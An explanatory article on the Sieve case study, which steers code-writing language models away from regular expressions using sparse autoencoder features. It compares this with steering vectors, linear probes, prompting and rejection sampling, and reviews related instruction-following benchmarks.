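# Sieve: steering a code-writing model with sparse autoencoders

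## The code-generation problem and the tools used on it

Sieve is a case study in steering a language model, which means changing its behaviour by editing its internal activations while it runs, without retraining it. Adam Karvonen, a machine-learning researcher then working as an independent consultant, wrote it with Dhruv Pai, Mason Wang and Ben Keigwin. Tilde Research, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, published it on its blog in December 2024 as "Sieve: SAEs Beat Baselines on a Real-World Task (A Code Generation Case Study)". SAEs, or sparse autoencoders, are small networks that break a model's activations down into parts that people can more easily interpret. The authors used them to stop language models from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for matching patterns in text, in the tests that the models generated. In the documentation of their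 code, Tilde Research's *Sieve*, they claim "Pareto dominance" for the SAE methods, meaning that for any setting of a rival method, some setting of an SAE method did at least as well on every measure and better on at least one.

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher who was not an author, wrote on the Alignment Forum that if the result was true, it was the first known use of SAEs on a problem found in the wild. Marks has worked with Karvonen, whose publication list includes several papers they co-authored. Most of what follows about the problem comes from the authors and from Marks's account of their post.

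### A test generator that kept writing regexes

The problem came from Benchify, a start-up built around formal methods, which verify software mathematically. Max von Hippel, a doctoral student at Northeastern University, and Juan Castaño, a business graduate of MIT, built the company, which joined the summer 2024 batch of the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Its first product was a code reviewer. At launch, Benchify said the tool wrote a "logical blueprint" of how a customer's code should behave, ran the code on thousands of generated inputs, and reported any input on which the code departed from the blueprint. Posner reports in *This tool finds errors in code and suggests how to fix them* that the early version handled only isolated Python functions.

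Fuzz testing runs a program on large amounts of pseudo-random input to expose faults such as memory corruption and parsing errors (Meta, *AutoPatchBench*, 2025). Crashes are obvious, but many functions go wrong without crashing. To catch those failures, the test also needs a rule that every correct output obeys, which is called property-based testing. Language models can write effective tests of this kind. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues used an agent to find bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most widely used Python packages.

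Suppose that a function called `slugify` turns the title of an article into the last part of its web address. It lowercases the letters, puts a hyphen between words and drops other punctuation. A fuzz test for it could look like this:

```python
import random, string

def random_title():
    chars = string.ascii_letters + " -!"
    length = random.randint(0, 40)
    return "".join(random.choice(chars) for _ in range(length))

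def test_slugify():
    for _ in range(10_000):
        slug = slugify(random_title())
        assert slug == slug.lower()
        assert " " not in slug
```

Testing a property doesn't require knowing the right slug for any particular title. This matters when a language model writes the test, because models are bad at predicting exact outputs. Benchify's *From TDD to Lightweight FM* (2025) describes a unit test that an AI coding tool wrote for a function that computes distances on the globe. The test expected 878.84 km between Berlin and Paris, with a tolerance of 1 km. The correct figure is 877.5 km, so a correct function fails the test. Testing a property such as "the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A" avoids this problem.

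It does not avoid every difficulty, and this is where regular expressions, or regexes, come in. A model might replace the last two lines of the `slugify` test with a single, stricter one:

```python
assert re.fullmatch(r"[a-z]+(-[a-z]+)*", slug)
```

The pattern matches one or more lowercase letters, followed by any number of groups that each consist of a hyphen and more letters. It checks more than the two plain assertions do, and would catch a doubled hyphen, for example. But about one random title in forty is empty and gives an empty slug, which the pattern doesn't match, so the test reports a bug in a correct function. False alarms like this from a code reviewer waste the customer's time, because the customer has to investigate before finding out that the tool was wrong. According to the Sieve post, Benchify had observed that a model was much more likely to write a test without false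 positives when it used ordinary string methods, even if the test then covered less. The company preferred string methods because of the mistakes its models made, not because regexes are wrong in themselves.

Benchify told the models in the prompt not to use regexes, but they kept using them. According to Marks, the instructions were long and complicated, and the models had trouble following all of them at once. The existing prompt worked well enough for the other rules, but when Benchify changed it to fix the regex rule, the models began to misbehave in other ways, which Marks likens to a game of whack-a-mole. Pai added in a discussion of the post that repeating the prohibition just before the model began to write had not helped, though Pai called this very circumstantial evidence. Benchify had also tried having a second model rewrite the answers, but dropped that too.

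These reports are secondhand or thirdhand. They come from the company through the authors, and partly through Marks, who introduces the failed fixes with the word "apparently". Benchify's later history supports the general picture. When Benchify announced a new product, it explained that unreliable test harnesses written by language models had kept breaking the code reviewer, and that it had switched to repairing generated code. The announcement doesn't mention regexes, so it confirms that the company had trouble with model-written tests but not how much of that trouble better prompting could have fixed. The main dispute about the study became whether the company and the authors had tried all the simple remedies.

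### The residual stream and sparse autoencoders

If a model doesn't follow its instructions, another option is to intervene inside it. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. For each token it carries a vector from layer to layer, and each layer adds its results to that vector. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. In GPT-3 it has 12,288 numbers and passes through 96 layers, according to Karvonen's June 2024 introduction, *An Intuitive Explanation of Sparse Autoencoders*. The vector accumulates the information that the model uses to predict the next token. Halfway through a line of test code, that information may well include signs that the model is about to write a regex.

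Single units inside a network seldom stand for single concepts, which makes the network's activations hard to interpret. Karvonen mentions a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions in activation space (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026). The overlap does little harm as long as only a few of the concepts are present at once.

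A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It takes an activation vector x and computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The resulting vector z is much longer than x. For GPT-3, an SAE four times as wide as the residual stream would have 49,152 entries in z, and its designers would typically aim for fewer than 100 to be nonzero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds an approximation x̂ of x from the nonzero entries.

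In the simplest version σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity in z, and the coefficient λ sets its weight relative to the first. Without the second term, a network with a wider middle than its input could just copy the input through. Other designs build the sparsity into σ. The SAEs that the Sieve team trained for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, are TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest entries of z and set the rest to zero. The model card, Tilde Research's *sieve_coding*, gives k as 64 and 512. For Google's Gemma 2 models, the team used ready-made SAEs from a public collection that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) present in *Gemma Scope*. These use JumpReLU, a function that zeroes any entry below a threshold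 learned in training. One in Sieve's sample code has about 16,000 entries in z, of which 71 on average are active at a token.

Each entry of z belongs to one feature. A feature has two parts. Its row of the encoder matrix, eᵢ, determines how strongly it is active, through the product eᵢ · x. Its column of the decoder matrix, dᵢ, is the direction that it adds to the reconstruction, so that the decoder's line can equally be written as a sum:

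x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The encoder row and decoder column do different jobs and usually point in different directions. Karvonen reports a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between them, where 1 would mean the same direction. The encoder row has to detect its concept while ignoring similar ones, whereas the decoder column has to represent the concept itself. In a task like Benchify's, the encoder row is useful for detecting a regex and the decoder column for steering the model away from it.

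Training an SAE does not label its features, so researchers interpret each one afterwards. They collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what those passages have in common, or ask a language model to propose a label. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) describe this procedure in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They mapped 16,384 features from Gemma Scope and found that many related to programming. A concept as specific as a regex could therefore plausibly have its own feature, although no SAE guarantees one for any given concept.

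Once a feature has a label, steering with it is simple. Its decoder direction dᵢ has the same shape as the activation, so one can add a multiple of dᵢ to the residual stream or subtract it. Researchers at Anthropic did this in a Claude model with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then brought up the bridge in every response. The example shows that steering can strongly change a model's output, even in responses where the feature is irrelevant. Sieve's preferred variant steers only where the feature is active.

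### Steering vectors and linear probes

SAEs are a late arrival among steering methods. The older way to get a direction is to compare activations on examples that differ in the behaviour of interest. Activation Addition, an early form, uses a single pair of prompts and subtracts one activation from the other. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) introduced, averages over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise. With N pairs, and with aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ for the activations at one layer on the example that shows the behaviour and the one that does not, the steering vector is

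v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Steering replaces the activation x with x + λv, where λ here sets the strength. A positive λ encourages the behaviour and a negative one discourages it. The standard recipe, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes alongside several others, adds λv at every token position during generation. A model steered away from regexes in this way gets the same push when it is writing an import statement or a comment as when it is about to write a regex.

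A linear probe starts from the same sort of data but treats the matter as classification. Someone labels a set of activations, 1 where the concept is present and 0 where it is absent, and fits a weight vector w and a bias b so that

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

comes as close as possible to the labels. The output p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Since w is a direction in the same space as the residual stream, researchers can also steer with it.

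An SAE feature, a CAA vector and a probe can each detect a concept in the same way, by taking the dot product of one fixed vector with x and checking whether the result is large. The Sieve code includes a script that compares them as classifiers used this way. They differ in where the vector comes from.

The two halves of the dataset used to make a probe or a CAA vector must differ in the behaviour and, as far as possible, in nothing else, because the calculation will pick up any other difference just as readily. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) used multiple-choice questions and randomised whether the desired answer was option A or option B. Had it always been A, the resulting vector could simply have encoded the letter A. The same problem is harder to notice with regexes. If the examples with regexes all check email addresses and the examples without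 them all sort numbers, a probe can get a perfect score by recognising email addresses. A dataset that isolates the behaviour would need matched pieces of code that do the same job, once with a regex and once with string methods, across the range of programs that the model will handle. Sieve had to generate data for its probes before training them, and according to its documentation, this is why the probe experiments take longer to run.

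An SAE is trained without such labels, using an objective that rewards only reconstruction and sparsity. After training, someone searches the learned dictionary for a feature that responds to regexes. A few examples may be enough for this, because the search only chooses among directions that already exist. A spurious correlation in the examples also matters less if no feature matches it.

This saving has limits for Sieve. Sieve trained its Llama SAEs on a billion tokens of Python code and coding instructions, and they are not recommended for general purposes, according to the model card. The training needed no regex labels, but it did use a corpus chosen from a domain where regexes are common. It took about nine hours on A100 chips, which is modest by the field's standards but far more computation than a linear probe needs once its dataset exists. How much the SAE saves therefore depends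 on how hard it is to make a good set of labelled examples. For regexes, Marks thought this was "tricky and annoying" more than fundamentally difficult.

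## How Sieve stops a model from writing regular expressions

Sieve detects regexes with a feature's encoder row and steers the model away from them with the same feature's decoder column. The team had to choose an SAE, a layer and features, and decide when to steer and how strongly.

### The SAE, the features and the layer

The team did not need to train an SAE for Gemma. Lieberum and colleagues had already released Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, so the team could try another layer by downloading its SAE. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of these SAEs on the base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions. They also trained some on the instruction-tuned 9B model, but none on the instruction-tuned 2B model. Anyone who steers the instruction-tuned 2B model with Gemma Scope therefore uses an SAE from the base model and relies on the two models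 having similar activations.

Sieve's documentation is misleading about which Gemma model Sieve used. The sample code from Tilde Research loads `gemma-2b-it`, a first-generation Gemma model, with a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 8. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, lists this SAE under Gemma 2 2B. The older model's residual stream has 2,048 numbers and Gemma 2 2B's has 2,304, according to Google's technical reports, *Gemma* (2024) and *Gemma 2* (2024). The SAE's encoder rows have 2,304 entries and can't form a dot product with a vector of 2,048, so the sample can't work as written. The intended model was almost certainly `gemma-2-2b-it`, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, whose name differs by two characters. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) studied both models, using newly trained SAEs for the older one and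 Gemma Scope for the newer.

Gemma Scope doesn't cover Llama, so the team trained TopK SAEs directly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, at layers 8, 10 and 12. According to Tilde Research's model card, the billion training tokens came from Python material from Stack Overflow and a set of tested Python exercises. This narrow corpus helps because an SAE has a fixed number of features, and training only on code can leave more of them for distinctions within code, such as the one between a regex and an ordinary string.

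The next step is to find the features that fire on regexes. Sieve sets the layer and the chosen feature numbers in a source file, which a user has to edit to change them. Farrell and colleagues used a simple method to choose features when removing hazardous biological knowledge from a model. They measured how often each feature fired on text about bioweapons and on ordinary Wikipedia text. They discarded any feature that fired too often on the ordinary text, for example on more than 1% of tokens, and ranked the rest by how often they fired on the hazardous text. For regexes, the two collections would be code with regexes and code without. The filter would remove features for quoted strings or for Python in general, which fire constantly whether or not the code contains regexes.

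A good feature must also fire early enough, ideally while the model is still choosing its approach. If it responds only to the pattern itself, the model has already written `re.fullmatch(` by the time the edit begins, and pushing it away from regexes then may only leave a broken line. Karvonen said in the discussion of the post that a model is often committed to a regex before it reaches the line that contains one, for instance by skipping an import or a variable that the alternative would need.

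The choice of layer involves a similar compromise. Early layers carry little more than the words themselves, and late layers leave the model little room to act on an edit. Layer 8 of 26 in Gemma and layers 8 to 12 of 32 in Llama fall between these extremes. Researchers have no settled rule for choosing a layer. Farrell and colleagues got their main results for Gemma 2 2B at layer 3, whereas Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, used layer 7 and left finding the best layer to future work. Sieve's source file still contains a Llama feature for layer 8 that the team switched off, which suggests they also compared layers by trial.

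### When to intervene

The interventions in Sieve's code fit a formula from Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*:

x′ = x + m α v

Here v is a direction, α is the strength of the edit, and m is 1 at tokens that receive the edit and 0 at all others. Sieve's documentation explains the options only briefly, so the descriptions below rely on the usual meanings of the terms.

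| Intervention | Direction v | Tokens that receive the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Constant SAE | Decoder direction of the regex feature | Every token |
| Conditional SAE, per token | Decoder direction of the regex feature | Tokens at which the feature is active |
| Conditional SAE, per input | Decoder direction of the regex feature | Every token, but only for inputs on which the feature is active |
| Constant steering vector | Vector from contrasting examples, as in CAA | Every token |
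| Probe-based | Weight vector of a linear probe | Every token, or those that the probe flags |

The constant versions are the simplest, and they can't miss a regex by failing to detect it, but they also edit all the unrelated code. The per-input version leaves unrelated requests alone, which would help on a general test of the model's knowledge. It may help much less on Benchify's task, where the prompt mentions regexes in order to forbid them. If the feature fires on that instruction, the per-input version edits every token of every answer, just like constant steering.

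Per-token steering makes the fewest edits. Its usual form is conditional clamping. The SAE splits an activation x into its reconstruction x̂ and an error, x − x̂. Clamping one feature from z to a chosen value c changes the reconstruction by (c − z)d, where d is the feature's decoder direction. If the error is then added back, everything else cancels, and the rule becomes

x′ = x + (c − z)d if z is above a threshold

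x′ = x otherwise

This is the general form, and the exact rule in Sieve's code may differ in detail. Marks looked at the code and describes a matching method in *Sam Marks's Shortform*: the code computes the activations of the specified features and shifts the model's activation along their decoder directions by a corresponding amount.

An example with made-up numbers shows how clamping differs from constant steering. Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, and the regex feature has a bias of −1.4 and the same encoder and decoder direction, d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The threshold and c are both zero, so clamping removes the feature.

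Token A comes just before a regex and has the activation (4, 5, 1). The feature's activation is

z = 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 − 1.4 = 5

and the edit gives

x′ = (4, 5, 1) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1, 1, 1)

Token B is in a comment and has the activation (1, 0.5, 2). The encoder gives 0.6 + 0.4 − 1.4 = −0.4, which the SAE sets to zero. The feature is inactive, so Sieve leaves the token's activation unchanged.

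Constant steering by −5d has exactly the same effect on token A, but it also moves token B to (−2, −3.5, 2). The edit has a length of 5, while token B's whole activation has a length of about 2.3, so the edit overwhelms what the model had stored there. The third number stays the same in both cases because d has no component in that dimension. In a real model, many concepts overlap with d at least slightly, and constant steering disturbs all of them at every token.

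An edit to a comment can also affect the code that follows it, because attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. If a test has 400 tokens and the feature fires on 20 of them, constant steering edits all 400, including 380 where there was nothing to correct.

With c = 0, no separate condition is needed, because the shift (0 − z)d is zero wherever the feature is inactive. The condition matters when c is negative, because clamping to −10 without it would add −10d to every token where the feature is inactive, which amounts to constant steering.

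Eshraghi and colleagues tested the general principle. They held the direction, strength and fraction of steered tokens fixed, and varied only which tokens each method steered. Choosing the tokens whose activations were furthest from the desired behaviour changed the output more and preserved fluency better than the other rules they compared, except for a second rule of their own, which also took account of recent tokens and matched or beat it. They tested two base models on targets such as toxicity, not on code, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to Sieve. A detector that checks one token at a time can't distinguish a passing resemblance to a regex from a plan to write one that has developed over several lines. Per-token clamping shares this weakness, which their second rule addresses.

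Per-token steering also depends on the accuracy of its detector, since a false positive damages a token that needed no edit and a missed regex gets through. Khoriaty and colleagues found that few features were ever exactly zero and suspected that clamping on the faintest activity produced many false positives, so they raised the threshold slightly above zero.

### How strongly to push

Setting the feature to zero can be too weak. Farrell and colleagues examined a feature for evolution and natural selection that fired on a question about bats, which the model answered correctly with more than 99% confidence. Clamping the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and clamping it to −5 had little. Between −10 and −15 the model began to lose confidence in the right answer, and by about −20 it gave a wrong one with more than 99% confidence. The feature's highest recorded activation was 10.88,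 so the setting that produced the wrong answer was nearly twice as large, in the negative direction.

Part of the reason may lie in the geometry. If the encoder row e and the decoder direction d differ, running the encoder again after the edit, before the SAE sets small values to zero, gives

z + (c − z)(e · d)

which equals c only if e · d is exactly 1. In the example above it is, so the feature disappears completely. In a real SAE some of it may remain, and other features may carry related information that the edit doesn't touch.

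In the same experiment, going below −20 no longer changed the answer, but it did more damage elsewhere. The increase in the model's loss, or prediction error, on ordinary web text compared with the unmodified model grew by several orders of magnitude, although it remained very small in absolute terms. Khoriaty and colleagues used a much more negative value, −300, on five features of the Gemma 2 2B base model. Its accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 58.6% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its accuracy on unrelated subjects fell from 57.1% to 55.2%. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) instead amplified features for refusing harmful requests, which made the model harder to misuse but also reduced its general abilities.

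A strong edit can also succeed for the wrong reason. Farrell and colleagues kept their detector but replaced the decoder directions with those of random features. The method then worked much less well in the newer Gemma model but just as well in the older one. The older model's result suggests that any large edit at the right moment was enough to disrupt its answer. A code generator could likewise stop writing regexes because the edit disrupts its output whenever the feature fires. Counting regexes would not reveal this, so someone also has to check that the resulting tests run.

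Besides clamping, one can set the strength by subtracting a fixed multiple of d wherever the feature is active, or by multiplying the feature's activation by a negative number. Farrell and colleagues found that clamping to a fixed negative value had fewer side effects than multiplying, especially with several features at once. In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, clamping did worse on average than adding the decoder direction, though its results were much better on the larger of the two models tested. But *AxBench* measured how well a method made a model bring up a concept, whereas Sieve suppresses one.

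Features differ in how large their activations get, so a strength that suits one feature is a poor guide to the right strength for another. Sieve's main script therefore repeats the experiment for each intervention over a range of strengths, using a setting called `scale`, to produce a curve of results for each method.

### What it costs to run

Sieve makes the edit with a forward hook, a function that runs each time a chosen layer finishes and can change its output before the next layer receives it. The hook doesn't change the model's weights, so removing it restores the original model.

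The hook computes only the chosen features, which Marks notes takes less compute than running the whole SAE. For one feature in Gemma 2 2B, the hook computes a dot product with 2,304 entries and, if the feature is active, adds a vector of the same length. This takes about 4,600 multiplications per token. The full SAE, with some 16,000 features, would need about 75 million. That is still less than 4% of the model's own computation, since the model has about two billion parameters outside its embeddings. Marks thought that running the full SAE might have been acceptable too.

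For the Llama SAEs, the shortcut is approximate. A TopK SAE keeps a feature only if its activation is among the k largest, and checking this requires computing all the others. A hook that computes one feature alone will sometimes count it as active when the full SAE would have set it to zero. A higher threshold can prevent some of these errors.

The experiments took far more computing time than the edits did. Each method needed about eight hours on a single GPU, with 200 generated answers per evaluation. Users can split the methods across several GPUs.

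The software around the hook is the greater obstacle to everyday use. Sieve runs on Transformers, a Hugging Face library that makes it easy to modify a model. Someone replying under Marks's comment pointed out that Transformers is much slower than vLLM, a system built for serving models to many users, and probably too slow for production. The team replied that they had chosen it to keep the demonstration simple, and that Benchify had not deployed the method.

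Another reader suggested building the edit into the model as an extra, almost empty layer, so that a fast server could run the result like any other model. This suits clamping to zero well, because a feed-forward layer with a single ReLU unit can subtract zd. Gemma 2's layers use GeGLU instead of ReLU, so the extra layer could only approximate the edit in that model.

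## What Sieve was compared with, and what was left untested

Sieve compares every intervention on the same task, generating tests without regexes. A stronger intervention should remove more regexes but also do more damage, so the comparison uses whole curves across a range of strengths instead of single settings. The main script in Tilde Research's code also collects answers from the unmodified model as a reference.

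Sieve measured how often the answers contained a regex and how good the generated code was, as graded by a language model. It also measured the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, to check for general damage to the model. Sieve reports that the SAE methods were Pareto dominant over contrastive activation addition (CAA) and linear probes. No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment.

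Each evaluation used only 200 answers. If a tenth of them contain a regex, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a method at 10% would be hard to tell apart from one at 7%, though a large gap would still be clear. The sample settings also list three SAE interventions but only one steering vector, so the SAE methods had more chances to reach the frontier by luck.

MMLU favours conditional steering almost by design, because a regex feature should rarely fire on a question about law or anatomy, and per-token steering changes nothing where the feature doesn't fire. A good score therefore shows that the method leaves unrelated requests alone, but gives little evidence of whether it damages the code it does edit. That is left to the quality score, which depends on the model that did the grading. Benchify avoided regexes because they led to false alarms, which can be counted directly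 by running each generated test on a function known to be correct. The documentation doesn't mention such a count.

CAA and probes were the only rivals that the authors put on the same curves. The other obvious remedies had a looser trial or none:

| Alternative | Who tried it | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CAA steering vector | The authors, head to head | SAE methods did better |
| Linear probe | The authors, head to head | SAE methods did better |
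| Changing the prompt | Benchify earlier, the authors informally | Regexes persisted or other rules broke |
| Rewriting by a second model | Benchify earlier | Benchify dropped it |
| Rejecting answers with regexes and sampling again | Nobody | Karvonen expected it to do well |
| Rewinding and inserting a comment | Nobody | Pai thought it reasonable but expensive |

### Why the SAE might have beaten the probes

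Marks offered two explanations for the result. The first was that good labelled data were scarce, which hurts a probe more than an SAE. The second was that steering with an SAE feature had fewer side effects than the alternatives.

Marks had long argued that interpretability would be most useful where something structural prevents researchers from collecting good labels, but doubted that regexes were such a case. Marks guessed that someone skilled at generating synthetic data could probably train a probe that outperformed the SAE, and put the chance that the authors had just been unlucky with their dataset at about 30%. Even then, Marks thought it would count in favour of SAEs that the authors had not needed that skill.

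There is reason to go further than Marks did. A regex is easy to recognise in finished code, so a short program can label any number of the model's own answers. It is harder to make sure that a probe learns to detect regexes and not, say, email addresses. Sampling the same prompt many times would help, because it would produce answers with and without a regex that all test the same function. This would supply matched pairs and require little beyond computing time, except on prompts where the model always or never uses a regex.

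The second explanation surprised Marks more. Prompts are written in ordinary language, so it should usually be possible to write one that specifies the behaviour precisely, whereas steering with SAE features often has unintended effects. One reader of the discussion found the result less surprising, because a prompt is present on every input while a conditional edit does nothing unless the feature fires. The benefit then depends on how well the encoder row works as a classifier.

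Sieve's advantage may come more from steering only at selected tokens than from the SAE. The steering vector in the sample settings applies at every token, so comparing it with per-token SAE steering changes both the direction and the timing. A fairer comparison would use a probe to detect the regex and apply a CAA vector only at the tokens the probe flags. The documentation lists probe-based steering but doesn't explain when it applies.

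Another way to make the edit depend on the activation needs neither an SAE nor a threshold. For a direction v of length 1, it subtracts whatever the activation already has along v:

x′ = x − (v · x)v

The same reader expected this to do little harm unless the direction was present. It works with a CAA vector or a probe's weights, and would have been a natural addition to the list of interventions.

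### Whether better prompting or a better model would have been enough

Benchify tried prompting before the study, but nobody scored those attempts on the authors' curves. The authors also tried repeating the prohibition, which did not help, but Pai called this only "very circumstantial evidence". Marks had run into similar trouble with long system prompts and would have been surprised if a simple change had worked, but still wanted someone independent to check.

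Marks also guessed that the problem would disappear as models grew larger and could follow detailed instructions without any intervention in their activations. Several groups have since measured how many instructions a model can follow at once. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models writing tasks with one to twelve constraints, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and checked the answers with fixed rules instead of a language model. The table shows the number of constraints at which the share of fully correct answers first fell below half.

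| Model | Constraints at which full success fell below 50% |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 3 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 3 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 |

Size alone made little difference in Llama 3.1, the one family where its effect can be isolated. The 405B model has almost six times as many parameters as the 70B model, but it satisfied every constraint in 12.4% of all its answers, compared with 11.6% for the 70B model. The gains between successive GPT and Claude releases were much larger. Marks's guess therefore looks more accurate for newer models than for bigger ones.

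Even so, models still struggle with long lists of rules. Kutomanov (2026) reviews several measurements of this in *Instruction Capacity*. IFScale asked 20 models to include up to 500 given words in a business report, and the best model included 68% of them when given all 500. AgentIF used long prompts from real AI agents, full of conditions and tool descriptions, and the best model completely obeyed fewer than 30% of the prompts. In code generation, *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested ten models with up to six style instructions and found that performance fell consistently as the number of instructions rose. *ComplexIF* (November 2026) confirms that frontier models now score almost perfectly on IFEval, an older and simpler benchmark. But none of the 14 models it tested came close to solving ComplexIF's conversations, in which several constraints apply over many turns.

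This literature also describes a problem similar to Benchify's whack-a-mole. Kutomanov describes experiments by Mittal in which requiring answers in a particular form could make a model worse at the task itself. One model's accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 93% to 27%.

Some results from the same experiments fit Benchify's explanation less well. When Mittal made the accompanying task harder, compliance with prohibitions hardly fell, while compliance with requirements about the end of the answer fell most. Vasileva found that models still followed constraints that require a single yes-or-no decision well as more constraints were added. A ban on regexes looks more like one of these than like a word count, which the model has to track throughout. Crowding by other instructions may therefore be only part of the reason the models ignored the ban. They may also have had a strong tendency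 to check strings with regexes, which are common in the Python code they were trained on.

Repeating an instruction often works, too. In Mittal's experiments, restating it at the end of the prompt brought compliance back to 90–100% in many cases. These were different tasks and mostly different models, so they don't refute what Pai saw. But given these results, an informal trial is a weak reason to rule out prompting, especially when the authors already had a script that could have scored a few rewritten prompts on the same 200 answers. They could also have used it to test a larger model with Benchify's original prompt. The models in the study have about two and eight billion parameters, and the documentation lists no run with a larger one.

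### Rejecting the answer and trying again

A reader of Marks's post raised a more basic objection. A program can find a regex in text without looking inside the model, so it could discard any line that contains one and have the model generate that line again, a method called rejection sampling. Both rejection sampling and an SAE need some custom code to run quickly.

In Python the check can be very short, because code that uses the standard regex library has to import it first:

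```python
import ast

def imports_regex(code):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(code)):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            if any(name.name == "re" for name in node.names):
                return True
        if isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom) and node.module == "re":
            return True
    return False
```

This misses a few cases, such as Pandas methods that accept a regex without the import, but a longer list of names would catch most of them. The study needed a similar automatic check to measure regex use, and that check could have served as the filter.

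Rejection sampling has an advantage over every form of steering, which is that it leaves the model alone. An accepted answer is one that the unmodified model would have written anyway. There are no strengths to tune, and no activations to damage. The price is the computing time spent on rejected answers. If each attempt breaks a rule with probability f, the expected number of attempts is

1 / (1 − f)

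and with n rules that fail independently it is

1 / (1 − f)ⁿ

Another reader used this arithmetic to defend steering:

| Failure rate per rule | Attempts with one rule | Attempts with twenty rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 8.2 |
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.2 |

A method that cuts each rule's failure rate from 10% to 1% saves about seven attempts per answer when there are twenty unreliable rules, but only a tenth of an attempt when there is one. These figures assume that failures are independent, which is reasonable because Vasileva found only weak correlations between them. Vasileva also found that giving a model five tries let it handle only one or two more constraints before its chance of meeting them all fell below half, so resampling helps little with a long list of rules.

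Benchify, however, had only one failing rule. A reply in the discussion pointed out that Benchify's prompt already worked well enough for its other rules, so the left-hand column is the relevant one. The same reply warned that correcting many behaviours with SAEs could cause problems, because each correction adds another edit to the model's activations. Steering twenty behaviours at once might not bring every failure rate down to 1% without harming the code.

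The 10% figure was only an illustration, though. Marks wondered whether regexes appeared in too large a share of the answers for resampling to be practical. At a failure rate of 50% the expected number of attempts is two, and at 90% it is ten. Estimating attempts from the overall failure rate can also give too low a number when the rate varies between prompts. If half of the prompts never produce a regex and the other half produce one 90% of the time, the overall failure rate is 45%, which suggests 1.8 attempts per answer. The true average is 5.5, because the difficult prompts need ten attempts each. Whether rejection sampling would have been practical therefore depends on how the regexes were spread across Benchify's prompts, and measuring that requires only the unmodified model.

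Because models often commit to a regex early, Marks and Karvonen both thought whole blocks of code would have to be resampled. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, had suggested avoiding starting over by having a program check the output about every 100 tokens. If it found a regex, it would go back about 100 tokens, insert a comment such as "Don't use regex here", and let the model continue from there.

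Pai called this a reasonable baseline but objected that resampling took a lot of compute and that the comment was hard to insert usefully. Pai also saw no principled reason why the repeated prohibition, which had already failed, should do much worse than Conmy's comment. A reader responded to the objection about compute. A transformer can keep its intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory, in a KV cache, so everything before the new starting point is still available after a rewind. If a regex turns up at token 300 of a 400-token test, starting again means generating 700 tokens in total, while going back 100 means generating about 500, plus a short comment for the model to read.

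The difficulty of placing the comment is more serious. A comment inserted into a quoted string becomes part of the string, so the program has to find a safe line. And if the model settled on a regex 250 tokens earlier, for example by importing the library at the top of the file, rewinding 100 tokens leaves that decision in place. Both problems have engineering solutions, such as rewinding to the import. Pai's comparison with the repeated prompt is also inexact, because Conmy's comment would appear next to the code where the model had just gone wrong, and the rewind gives the model another chance even if the comment has no effect.

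The main objection came from a reader, who urged the team to test rejection sampling unless Benchify had a practical reason against it. Karvonen conceded that the team had not considered it, and that it was a strong baseline that would probably perform well on this task. No such test seems to have followed. Without one, the study supports a claim about which steering method worked best, but leaves open whether Benchify needed steering at all.

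### What became of the method

Marks wanted to know whether Benchify would deploy the system or discover a flaw that had gone unnoticed. Neither happened. Karvonen explained that the team had left it as a case study because Benchify was prioritizing parts of its software that didn't involve machine learning. Benchify later moved from reviewing code to repairing it, which removed much of the original need. The lack of a deployment is therefore weak evidence about the method's quality, but it also means that the method was never tested in production on customers' code.

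The authors began looking for similar problems at other companies, partly because Benchify preferred to keep the details of its internal tools private. Karvonen said they were most interested in tasks where string matching can't determine whether the model has succeeded, since steering is most likely to be practical there. A slightly too deferential tone would be an example, because no short program can detect it reliably.

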